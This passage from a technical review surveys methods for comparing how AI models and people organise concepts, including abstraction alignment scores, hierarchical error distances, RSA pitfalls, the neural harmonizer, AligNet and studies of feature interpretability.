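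The overlap could also partly come from the sentences, which another language model wrote. A text about cats often mentions dogs, so some neurons may respond to the topic of pets and count as experts on both. The similarities would then look human-like even if the model's concepts of a cat and a dog were not closely related. The smallest model's high score is another reason for caution, because Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be too easy to separate good models from bad ones.

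### How much depends on the method and the names

Studies can find different numbers of concepts, even in the same data. The 2019 paper found 49 dimensions behind human odd-one-out choices. Hebart and colleagues found 66 with more data, and Mahner and colleagues found 68 in the same data as Hebart. Repeating the same method can also change the result. Most of the dimensions that Du and colleagues found were stable, but one of Gemini's had an average correlation of only 0.22 with its closest match in other runs, below the 0.4 cut-off they used to count two dimensions as matching.

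Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) cites one paper that found different features in autoencoders trained on the same data, and another that found no standard set of units. Researchers should therefore repeat the extraction several times, preferably with more than one method, and report only the matches that persist. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that several specialised features may together cover one human concept, so a method that allows only one-to-one matches will understate the agreement.

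Naming the dimensions adds a separate source of error. Mahner and colleagues' two experts disagreed about 18% of the time on whether a dimension was visual or semantic, and a third person had to decide. Many dimensions also have no obvious name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 human dimensions, which include "decay-related or grainy" and "music-related, hearing-related, or hobby-related". Someone who shortened these to "grainy" and "musical" might see a match with a model, or a mismatch, that the numbers don't support.

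Automatic descriptions can mislead in the same way. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined language-model features with "coffee" in their automatic labels. All of them responded to at least one coffee-related term, but only five responded to "macchiato". Those that responded to "cappuccino" did so only at the fragment "app", which also begins "apple". Two models could therefore each have a feature labeled "coffee" even if the two features have little in common.

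It's safer to match concepts by their values across the same items and name them afterwards. Researchers can then test a name by changing one property at a time. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this with pairs of images that differ in only one labelled attribute, and checks whether the matching features change in the right direction. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses no names and tests whether the overlap between words' active features follows human categories, and whether it reflects which members of a category people consider most typical.

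## Comparing how concepts are related: abstraction alignment

A model and a person can have the same concepts but organise them differently. A biologist groups sharks with other fish and whales with other mammals, but a model that has learned only from small photographs may group sharks with whales because both are large, grey and surrounded by water. Matching concepts one at a time would miss this difference. The difference matters because people use broad groups to infer facts about unfamiliar things. For example, someone who learns that an unfamiliar sea animal is a mammal will expect it to breathe air.

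*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such differences in a model's uncertainty. It assumes that a model confuses things it represents as similar, so a model that groups concepts as people do should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles. The method measures how much of the model's uncertainty stays within the groups of a human-written hierarchy.

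### Fitting a model's answers to a hierarchy

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a human hierarchy that covers the task, such as WordNet or the ICD.
2. Match each of the model's possible outputs to a concept in the hierarchy. For an image classifier, the outputs are its labels. For a language model they are words, and the researcher picks the WordNet entry with the closest meaning.
3. Give the model an item, such as a photograph, and assign the probability of each output to its concept.
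4. Work upwards from the most specific concepts, adding each one's value to its parent's. The value of "flower" becomes the total probability of "poppy", "rose", "tulip", "orchid" and "sunflower".

The result is a fitted abstraction graph, which shows the model's confidence at every level of abstraction. For example, a model might have only 30% confidence that a photograph shows a rose but 95% confidence that it shows a flower.

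### Three scores

The first score, abstraction match, measures how much uncertainty disappears when we move up a level. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one concept and rises as the probability spreads out:

$$H(V) = -\sum_{v \in V} v \ln v$$

Here $V$ contains the values of all the concepts on one level. If $l_h$ is the more specific level, $l_g$ the more general one, and $v_{ik}$ the value of concept $k$ for item $i$, the average match over a set of items $D$ is

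$$M(l_g,l_h)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\Big(H([v_{ik}]_{k\in l_h})-H([v_{ik}]_{k\in l_g})\Big).$$

Suppose a classifier splits its probability 60/20/20 between three labels. The entropy is 0.95 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whatever the labels are. The entropy one level up depends on which labels share a parent. These numbers are illustrative:

| 60% | 20% | 20% | Parents | Entropy one level up | Match |
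|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Maple | Willow | One: trees | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shark | Whale | Dolphin | Two: fish, aquatic mammals | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Elephant | Mushroom | Cloud | Three different ones | 0.95 | 0 |

In the first row, the model assigns all of its probability to trees and divides it only among species. In the second, the whale and the dolphin merge into one concept with 40% of the probability, which leaves a 60/40 split. In the third, moving up a level does not reduce the uncertainty.

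A match of 0 can also mean that the model had no uncertainty. The score doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that is certain a shark is a bicycle scores 0, and so does one that is certain it's a shark. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reveal little about a model that is confidently correct. The same is true of a model that is confidently wrong.

The second score, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the hierarchy, $s_a$ and $s_b$. It is the share of items for which the highest value in the first part exceeds the highest value in the second:

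$$P(s_a,s_b)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_{k\in s_a}v_{ik}>\max_{k\in s_b}v_{ik}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A researcher could use this score to check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to "painter" or "artist" as Claude Monet's profession. The comparison has to use the original probabilities, because after step 4 the value for "artist" includes the probability of "painter" and can never be lower.

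The third score, concept co-confusion, looks for pairs of concepts that share the model's probability:

$$C(n_k,n_l)=\frac{\sum_i H([v_{ik},v_{il}])}{\sum_i H([0.5,0.5])}$$

For a single item, values of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. High scores are most interesting for concepts that are far apart in the hierarchy. The formula as written has a flaw, because values of 0.4 and 0 give 0.53 even though the model assigned no probability to the second concept. Users should therefore check that the model assigned some probability to both concepts before drawing conclusions from a high score.

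An interactive tool displays these scores beside the hierarchy and the individual items. Users can also search for a pattern, such as every photograph for which the model split its probability among several labels with the same parent.

### An image classifier

Boggust and colleagues first applied the method to ResNet20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Its 100 labels are divided into 20 groups of five. Adding a root concept gives a three-level hierarchy of 121 concepts. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time.

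In nearly half of its predictions, the model concentrated its probability on one label or on labels in the same group. These predictions included just 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it spread its probability across at least four groups. Most of the mistakes therefore involved more than confusion between closely related labels. These shares depend on the cut-off below which a label's probability is ignored, since a classifier of this kind gives every label at least a tiny probability.

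The results varied a lot between groups. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, entropy fell by 74% when the labels were merged into groups such as "people". We need a chance level to judge this figure. If a model gave each label a probability of 1%, the entropy would be ln 100 = 4.61 for the labels and ln 20 = 3.00 for the groups, a fall of 35%. Real predictions concentrate on fewer labels, which usually lowers the chance level. Shuffling the labels between groups and repeating the calculation would give a proper baseline, as null calibration does for embeddings.

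Other groups, including "medium mammals" and "vehicles 2", did not account for the model's uncertainty. This may be partly because of how the hierarchy was designed. Its designers gave every group five labels, which forced them to divide vehicles into two groups rather arbitrarily, and an animal's size is hard to judge from a tiny photograph. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes groups things by colour instead, for example elephants with mushrooms because both are grey. Individual photographs can only suggest this explanation. A better test would be to change the colours, or to check whether a hierarchy based on colour removes more entropy.

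### Language models and specific answers

In the second case study, Boggust and colleagues examined whether language models give answers that are too general or too specific. They used five models from 2018 and 2019 and a benchmark of sentences with a missing word. For example, the benchmark accepts both a specific answer, "Alberta", and a general one, "Canada", for "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in". Using WordNet, they could compare many more answers, with over 1,500 concepts on nine levels for occupations alone.

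The table shows how often each model preferred the specific side, first for the benchmark's two answers, then for all the words at or below the specific answer against all the words above it:

| Model | Occupation, two answers | Occupation, all words | Location, two answers | Location, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 70.5% | 79.0% | 49.1% | 95.9% |
| BERT-large | 71.8% | 82.4% | 42.4% | 97.0% |
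| RoBERTa-base | 61.8% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4% | 82.4% | 43.3% | 97.9% |
| GPT-2 | 57.3% | 51.9% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers and that the older comparison hid this. The results for four of the models fit that conclusion, but GPT-2 had no such preference for occupations or locations. The high figures may also be partly due to WordNet, whose upper levels contain words like "object" and "entity". Few people would say that a ski resort is located in an entity, so a model's avoidance of the word may simply reflect ordinary usage.

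Three experts who test or build benchmarks for language models then tried the tool. They noticed that many small probabilities for specific answers could add up to a high probability for a more general one. For example, when a model wrongly called Push Button a photographer instead of a composer, all its probability was on types of artist. One expert proposed having models answer with the most specific concept that passes a confidence threshold. Under that rule, this model would have correctly answered "artist".

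Another expert found that one model often confused lawyers with painters, and suspected that the training data was the cause. The tool can't confirm this, and the expert wanted to search the data for a link between the two.

### Medical records without a model

The third case study compared people's labels, rather than a model's answers, with the ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The labels came from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records in which medical coders have assigned ICD-9 codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures. Boggust and colleagues placed the codes from 3,372 records in a hierarchy of 21,116 concepts on seven levels. A concept's value was the number of codes at or below it.

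Two medical coders and two people who oversee the use of the codes at national health organisations examined the results. They thought the overall mix of diagnoses and procedures looked right, but there were few codes for pregnancy and childbirth. A model trained on these records might do badly at a maternity clinic. The experts also found too many codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions. When a code is too vague, coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details, partly because insurers want those details. The experts had found a real weakness, since the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next edition.

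Co-confusion has a different meaning here. Diabetes and high blood pressure often appear in the same record because many patients have both, rather than because someone confused them. The study shows that the method can help people check data before training, but it provides no evidence about how a model groups diseases.

Seven experts took part in the second and third studies, in six interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. Boggust and colleagues did not compare the tool with other methods. The interviews are good evidence that specialists can use a hierarchy to find things worth investigating, but much weaker evidence that they find more than they would without it.

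### Hierarchies as a scoring standard

Researchers have long used hierarchies to score mistakes. A common score finds the most specific concept that includes both the correct label, $y$, and the model's answer, $y'$. This is their lowest common ancestor, $N(y,y')$. The distance is

$$D(y',y)=f(y)-f(N(y,y')),$$

where $f$ measures how specific a concept is. The simplest choice is its depth in the hierarchy. In WordNet, "golden retriever" is at level 18 and "retriever" at level 17, so mistaking a golden retriever for another retriever costs 1. Mistaking it for a garbage truck costs 14, because the two meet only at level 4. The reverse mistake costs just 8, because "garbage truck" is at level 12. WordNet divides dogs more finely than trucks, and the score treats this as a difference in the severity of the mistakes.

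The early ImageNet competitions used such a distance, but researchers largely dropped it because they believed it ranked models in the same order as accuracy. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, found that this isn't always true. They tested 75 models on ImageNet and on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches. Models whose ImageNet mistakes were closer to the correct label tended to be more accurate on the unusual images, even when ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide. They explain this by the features each model relies on. A model that recognises an ostrich by its long legs and neck will sometimes mistake it for a flamingo, but those features are still there in a sketch. A model that relies on the grass around the ostrich may answer "lion", and a sketch may leave out the grass.

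The same result held for hierarchies built by a clustering algorithm. So the distance can help predict how well a model generalises, but the result doesn't show that the human hierarchy is special.

Evaluators can also use hierarchies to give credit for answers that are correct but vague. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that answers "conifer" when the label is "Norway spruce". If the full path is plant, tree, conifer, spruce, Norway spruce, the answer covers the first three concepts. All three are correct, so its precision is 3/3, but the path has five concepts, so its recall is 3/5. Hierarchical precision and recall are the counterparts of saliency coverage and ground truth coverage.

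Two models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. *H²EDL* (2026) tested classifiers on photographs of aircraft. One model named the right manufacturer in 46.2% of its errors, compared with 38.9% for a model with almost the same accuracy. But the distance between two classes in a hierarchy doesn't measure how harmful it is to confuse them. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole could be fatal, even if a hierarchy based on appearance puts the two side by side.

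Unlike abstraction match, distance scores use the correct answer, so they catch a model's confident mistakes. But they usually don't account for its second and third choices.

### Does confusion show how a model groups things?

Abstraction alignment assumes that a model's confusion between classes reflects similarity it has learned. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (Kang and Lin, 2021) provides some direct evidence for this. It builds hierarchies using only counts of which labels a classifier mistook for which, and the results were surprisingly sensible for images, languages and music genres.

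Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, tested the assumption more closely. They trained six image classifiers on 100 labels and compared three measures of how similar the labels were: the network's confusions, its last-layer weights for each label, and WordNet. The confusions matched both the weights and WordNet increasingly well for about 25 rounds of training, after which the agreement fell or levelled off. By the end, many of the remaining mistakes involved odd photographs, such as a dog hidden in a box, or questionable labels, such as a wok labelled as a pan. The mistakes still mostly involved similar labels, but confusions may become a poorer guide to how a model groups labels as the model improves.

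The weights are not an independent check, since the network uses them to compute its answers, but they can reveal similarities that WordNet leaves out. In *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025), one network treated coral reefs as similar to a fish that lives on them, and another treated toucans as similar to green mambas, perhaps because both have green markings. People notice such links too. A low abstraction match can therefore mean that a model groups things in a sensible way that WordNet doesn't use, such as by habitat or colour.

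**Training and calibration.** Some training methods hide similarities that a network has learned. Label smoothing, a common technique, sets the target for the correct label slightly below 1 and splits the remainder equally among the other labels. With 100 labels, the targets might be 0.901 for the correct label and 0.001 for each other label. For a photograph of a wolf, the network is therefore trained to treat "dog" and "lorry" as equally wrong. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that this erases information from the network's outputs. A network that met these targets exactly would have an abstraction match of about 24% on CIFAR-100 for any arrangement of the labels into groups of five.

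A model is calibrated if its confidence reflects its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers often improve calibration by making all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. Sharpening the 60/20/20 split between shark, whale and dolphin to 82/9/9 in this way would lower the match from 0.28 to 0.13, so comparisons between models need to account for calibration.

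Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* that calibrating the individual labels doesn't guarantee correct probabilities at each branch of a hierarchy. For example, a model's probabilities for individual tree species could be right on average, while its probability of "oak" given that the photograph shows a tree is wrong.

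The summed probabilities may also differ from the model's answer when it is asked about the broad group directly. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested this with two systems, Jev and Laya, that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Joy asked them to classify short texts into specific categories, summed the probabilities within each broad category, and compared the totals with direct answers about the broad categories. Making the two agree would have required moving, on average, 22% to 35% of Jev's probability and 42% to 69% of Laya's, depending on the dataset. The direct question also changed the wording and the options, so the gap doesn't show which answer better reflects what the system has learned, but it does show that a fitted graph is only one of several descriptions we could get of the same system.

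A model may reasonably confuse concepts from distant groups when an image is ambiguous. The photograph may be so blurred that people can't tell a shark from a whale either, or it may show both a dog and a bicycle. Boggust and colleagues count all uncertainty, whatever its cause, because they expect a model's typical groups to emerge over many images. That works if bad photographs are occasional, but not if some groups are consistently harder to see.

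Human soft labels record how many people chose each label for an image, so a researcher could pass them through the same hierarchy and compare how well people and the model each match it. Training affects how similar people and models are. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found that models trained on human soft labels for handwritten digits mirrored people's uncertainty, while models trained on synthetic labels did not.

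**Unsuitable hierarchies.** An accurate hierarchy can still be unsuited to the task, as a biological one would be for sorting photographs by appearance. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) found that similarity in WordNet and visual similarity are related but distinct. Hierarchies also have gaps, and most treat every member of a group as equally typical, although people consider some dogs more typical than others. Testing a model against two or three plausible hierarchies would show how much its score depends on which one is used.

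### Why a method that reads only outputs counts as representational

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes a common division of the field into behavioural methods, which study inputs and outputs, and representational methods, which study what happens inside a model. Boggust and colleagues describe abstraction alignment as both. The method examines only a model's outputs, but it uses the output probabilities as a proxy for how the model organises concepts internally. It likewise uses the hierarchy as a proxy for how people organise concepts.

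They base this on the general framework in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues. In that framework, different outputs prove that two systems have different representations only if both systems turn representations into outputs in the same way. A classifier and a committee of lexicographers don't, so a low abstraction match can come from how the model groups concepts or from the last step that turns its internal values into probabilities, as the sharpened 82/9/9 split illustrates.

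In return, the method works on any model that provides probabilities for all its possible answers, even if outside researchers can't inspect its internal values. Researchers with access to those values can look for the levels of a hierarchy directly. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* does this for vision models and reports that their internal representations do not capture all the levels, from fine to coarse, at which people organise concepts.

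## When the two kinds of method disagree, and which to use

A model's reasoning can appear similar to human reasoning on an explanation-based method and quite different on a representation-based one, or the reverse, as two hypothetical cases show.

### Same neighbours, different features

Suppose we test two models on photographs of cats, foxes, kettles and saucepans. The first model recognises things by their outline and the second by their surface. In these photographs, everything with four legs is furry and everything with a handle is shiny metal, so both models place cats beside foxes and kettles beside saucepans, as people do. Their neighbour lists therefore match people's equally well. If we add a chrome statue of a cat, the first model places it beside the cats and the second places it beside the kettles.

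A heatmap could show the difference without the statue. It should follow the edges of the ears and legs for the first model and cover the fur for the second. This requires a detailed heatmap and an equally detailed human reference. If the human reference is a box around the cat, both models can have a saliency coverage of 1, since the box contains both the outline and the fur.

### Same pixels, different neighbours

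Now suppose two models label a photograph "dog", and their heatmaps highlight exactly the same patch of the dog's face. Their coverage scores are then identical, whatever the human reference. But the same pixels can activate different concepts. Model C has learned to detect muzzles and pointed ears, which wolves also have. Model D has learned to detect things that are common in living rooms, including dogs' faces. Their neighbour lists are very different:

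| | Five nearest neighbours of "dog" | Similarity to people's list |
|---|---|---|
| People | Wolf, fox, coyote, jackal, cat | |
| Model C | Wolf, fox, coyote, cat, horse | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Model D | Sofa, cushion, rug, armchair, cat | 1/9 = 0.11 |

The difference matters when the models have to learn something new. If we show each model one dog labeled "animal", model C will probably extend the label to wolves, while model D may extend it to sofas.

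### Networks that rely on a single pixel

The first case also occurs in real networks. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured how far apart it placed the categories. They then added one pixel to every photograph, in a position set by its category. They chose the ten positions to mirror the first network's arrangement, so if it placed dogs near cats, the dog pixel was near the cat pixel.

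New networks trained on these photographs learned to rely entirely on the pixel. Their accuracy was perfect when it was present and near chance when it was absent. Yet on photographs with the pixel, their RSA scores with the first network were about as high as those between two normally trained networks. The scores were much lower when the ten pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's arrangement, even though these networks also relied on a single pixel.

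The team then replaced the first network with recordings from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They placed a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on pictures from eight categories. A network that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network that had learned from ordinary photographs.

Dujmović and colleagues' last experiment addresses the fair objection that nobody would arrange a set of photographs like this by accident. This time they ignored the brain data when choosing pixel positions and followed an ordinary hierarchy of categories. For example, they placed pixels for living things close together and far from those for objects. The resulting networks matched recordings from human brains as well as a normally trained network did, and better than networks trained with randomly placed pixels. Many natural cues could have the same structure,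 because dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as shape.

These experiments show that very different systems can get the same RSA score, but not that this has happened in any published comparison between models and people. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that finding the responsible cues in natural photographs would be hard. Checking a suspected cue is easier. For example, all the single-pixel networks had low RSA scores on photographs without the pixel. Heatmaps can help researchers suspect a cue in the first place, as they did in Bang and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares.

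Some philosophers would reply that a representation is only a pattern of similarities. On that view, the single-pixel network and the normal network do represent those photographs alike. But this similarity disappears when the photographs change, so it can't support a general claim about the two networks. It also doesn't show what psychologists usually want to know, such as whether a system identifies objects by their shape or by how they reflect light.

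RSA can also be misleading for other reasons. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that, in simple linear networks, the RSA score between two networks that compute the same function can vary unpredictably unless something constrains their internal representations. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two systems work differently. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that a few features can dominate a network's internal activity, and therefore its RSA score, even when the network also computes other features. *Dogs aren't Cars* finds a similar problem with CKA. When the test images cover many categories, the score mostly measures whether both models can tell the categories apart. In its tests, the models with the lowest capacity agreed most closely.

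### Whether the scores agree across models

If explanation-based and representation-based scores measured the same thing, models that did well on one would usually do well on the other. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) checked this for 42 vision models. One score measured how closely a model's heatmaps matched people's ClickMe maps, and another measured how well the model predicted people's odd-one-out choices. The rest compared the models with brain recordings or with human behaviour, such as which images people misclassify.

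The heatmap score did not correlate significantly with any other score, including the odd-one-out score. Weaker correlations may still exist, because Ahlert and colleagues used a very strict threshold to account for testing many pairs of scores. With 42 models, only correlations of about 0.5 or more would have passed it. They would probably have detected a strong correlation.

Ahlert and colleagues also examined 80 models with results on 69 measures of similarity to people or other primates, and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Noise could explain part of this, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it. Two measures of the same property should correlate at about 0.8 if repeating either one gives results that correlate at 0.8 with the first attempt. They conclude that similarity to human perception has several dimensions.

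Combining such scores into one number hides this. Brain-Score, a benchmark that many of these results come from, averages a brain score and a behaviour score. Behaviour scores vary more, so they explain 95% of the variation in the average, while brain scores explain 33%. The top two models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the brain score. Averaging a coverage score with a neighbour score could cause the same problem.

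*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared scores of both kinds with how people learn. In one task, 91 people saw 120 photographs one at a time and guessed which of two cartoon dinosaurs would want each object as a gift. The hidden rule depended on a single property, such as how metallic the object was. In the other, 82 people chose between pairs of photographs to earn rewards. The team tested how well the embeddings of 86 models predicted people's choices in both tasks.

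Models that matched people's odd-one-out judgments tended to predict these choices better (correlation 0.54), while models that matched ClickMe maps tended to predict them worse (−0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people's marks on individual pixels may conflict with matching how people organise objects by meaning.

Less interesting explanations are also possible. The hidden rules came from a space fitted to THINGS odd-one-out judgments, which gave that score an advantage. The models that best predicted people's choices were mostly versions of CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and differs from other models in many ways. The ClickMe comparison also depends on gradient heatmaps, whose rectangular patterns in transformers may explain some of the negative correlation.

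### Training on marked regions

Researchers have also trained models to be more human-like on one kind of measure, which can be used to test whether the models become more human-like on the other.

Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmonizer after finding that more accurate networks generally matched people's ClickMe maps less well. The best match, DenseNet121, reached 38% of the noise ceiling. ConvNeXt was the most accurate of the 84 networks, at 85.8%, but reached only 22%. BagNet33 matched people as well as ConvNeXt did, with an accuracy of 63%. The same trade-off appeared in an experiment with 199 people that used partly hidden photographs, as Linsley and colleagues' experiment did.

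The harmonizer adds a penalty for disagreeing with people's maps to the usual training for accuracy. If $m$ is the network's gradient heatmap for a photograph and $h$ is the ClickMe map, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

$$\lambda_1\sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(m))^{+} - z(P_i(h))^{+}\right\rVert + \text{classification error} + \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

$P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so the two maps must match in both outline and detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average areas. The last term discourages large weights $\theta_j$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

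Fel and colleagues trained four networks in this way, including a vision transformer. All four were more accurate and closer to the human maps than versions trained only to classify, so the trade-off is not inevitable, at least for networks of this size. As with the models trained to match gaze, it's harder to tell how far the networks' reasoning changed, because the evaluation used the same kind of heatmap as the training. A network might learn to produce the right heatmap without relying on the right features. Deletion tests on the trained networks, or heatmaps from a saliency method not used in training, would help to rule this out.

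### Training on similarity

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* introduces AligNet, which trains on similarity judgments instead. There are too few human judgments to train a large model directly, so the method uses a second model to produce more:

1. Take a large vision model and adjust its embeddings with a linear transformation until they predict people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of new choices, close to a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
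2. Group ImageNet photographs by their position in the teacher's embedding space. Use the groups to form sets of three photographs, typically with two that are closely related and one that isn't.
3. Record the probability that the teacher gives to each photograph being the odd one out.
4. Train other models until the similarities between their own embeddings produce roughly the same probabilities.

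The researchers tested the results on Levels, a new collection of human odd-one-out judgments with three kinds of question. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of people, where guessing would give 33%.

| Question | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three things from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
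| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions. One ordinary model placed lizards near plants and fruit, probably because of their colour, texture or background, and AligNet moved them towards other animals. Some trained models matched the majority answer more often than people agreed with one another, which is possible because a majority answer is less noisy than one person's.

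The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad distinctions, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. When a model trained with AligNet disagreed with a comparison model that lacked this training, every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model, so the improvement held for individuals and not only for their average.

AligNet also improved performance on practical tasks. When models learned categories from one labelled image per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are stronger evidence than the similarity scores because the training targeted those scores directly.

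### Whether one kind of training improves the other score

Demircan and colleagues compared harmonized models with models trained by gLocal, a forerunner of AligNet that also uses THINGS judgments. They measured how each kind of training changed a model relative to an ordinary version:

| | Harmonizer | gLocal |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between object categories | Lower in all models | Higher in all models |
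| Similarity to the space fitted to human judgments | Lower | Higher in most models |
| Average accuracy on the two learning tasks | Higher | Higher |
| Prediction of people's choices | Better for some models | Better for some models |

Training a model to match the regions people mark can therefore make its representation of object similarity less like people's. gLocal's advantage in the second row is expected, since it was trained on judgments from the same collection. The harmonizer's declines are more informative, because nothing in its training required them. Neither method consistently made models better at predicting what people would choose, so a gain on the training target doesn't guarantee more human-like behaviour elsewhere.

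Fitting models to human similarity judgments also makes the models more like one another. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared different networks' tables of distances between the THINGS images and found correlations that were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards. The AligNet models converged similarly. This is a problem for researchers who fit each model to human data before asking which is most human-like, because fitting removes much of the difference they want to measure.

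### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths offer a theoretical reason to expect human-like similarity to help a model learn. Suppose Alice wants to teach Bob about an object he has never seen. She can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the canoe?", and Bob has to place the object in his own mental space. If there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that an answer is wrong by Bob's lights, the information he gets from each answer, in bits, is

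$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

With no disagreement, each of Alice's answers gives Bob one bit of information. At 10% disagreement, he needs about 1.9 answers to get one bit, and at 30% he needs about 8.4. At 50%, her answers give him no information. At 90%, he again needs about 1.9, because he can assume the opposite of each answer. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped relationship, in which models with high or low similarity to people learn from fewer examples than models in between.

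They tested this with 491 vision models and more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The models had to learn 100 new categories of small photographs, given one to 80 examples of each. The most human-like models did far better than the others, and the results had the predicted U shape even after they corrected for accuracy on ImageNet. Human-like models were also more accurate on sketches and other unusual images.

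The theory explains the upper end of the U better than the lower end. Bob benefits from reversing the answers only if he and Alice disagree on more than half of the questions, which is more than they would if he guessed. A model can be among the least human-like of 491 without disagreeing with people that much. It may instead have found another good way to arrange images. Either way, Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient for learning from little data but isn't necessary.

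Overlap with marked regions hasn't had the same success. In Bang and colleagues' study, explanation alignment didn't predict how well models learned new categories from one example. The studies used different models and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but this finding fits the case of the dog and the sofa, in which a model can find the right part of an image and still group it with the wrong things.

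### Whether people can understand the model's features

Another hope is that a model whose similarities match human judgments will be easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by scoring each of six vision transformers on its overlap with regions people consider important and its match with human similarity judgments.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features (learned concepts) from each model. For each feature, participants saw one computer-generated image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, along with heatmaps of where it responded. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Other participants described features in words. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

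*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre) gives the similarity scores for the same six models. In the table, a clicking score of 50 is chance level. "Broad" similarity is about different kinds of object, and "fine" similarity is about small visual differences.

| Model | Clicking score | Broad similarity | Fine similarity |
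|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9% | 86.8% |

Clicking scores correlated at 0.84 with broad similarity, −0.41 with fine similarity and 0.14 with overlap with human-marked regions. Only the first correlation was statistically significant. The people who described features in words gave similar results. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand when a model's broad categories match people's, and that relying on the same image regions as people isn't enough.

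Six models are too few to be confident about this. The ordinary correlation is 0.84, but the rank correlation is 0.77, which isn't significant with so few models. On the broad questions in Levels, the correlation with clicking scores was 0.71, also not significant. The best predictor, at 0.91, was how small an area each feature responded to. Models with compact features may also happen to have human-like similarities, in which case the similarities might not be what helped. Testing the same models before and after AligNet training would be a better experiment, because the training deliberately changes the similarities.

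The study also shows why researchers shouldn't just ask people whether a feature makes sense. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which had the lowest clicking score.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what researchers want to find out. Coverage scores suit questions about a particular cue, and similarity judgments suit questions about how a model will extend what it knows. Researchers can compare two versions of a model without human data, unless they want to know whether the new version is closer to people.

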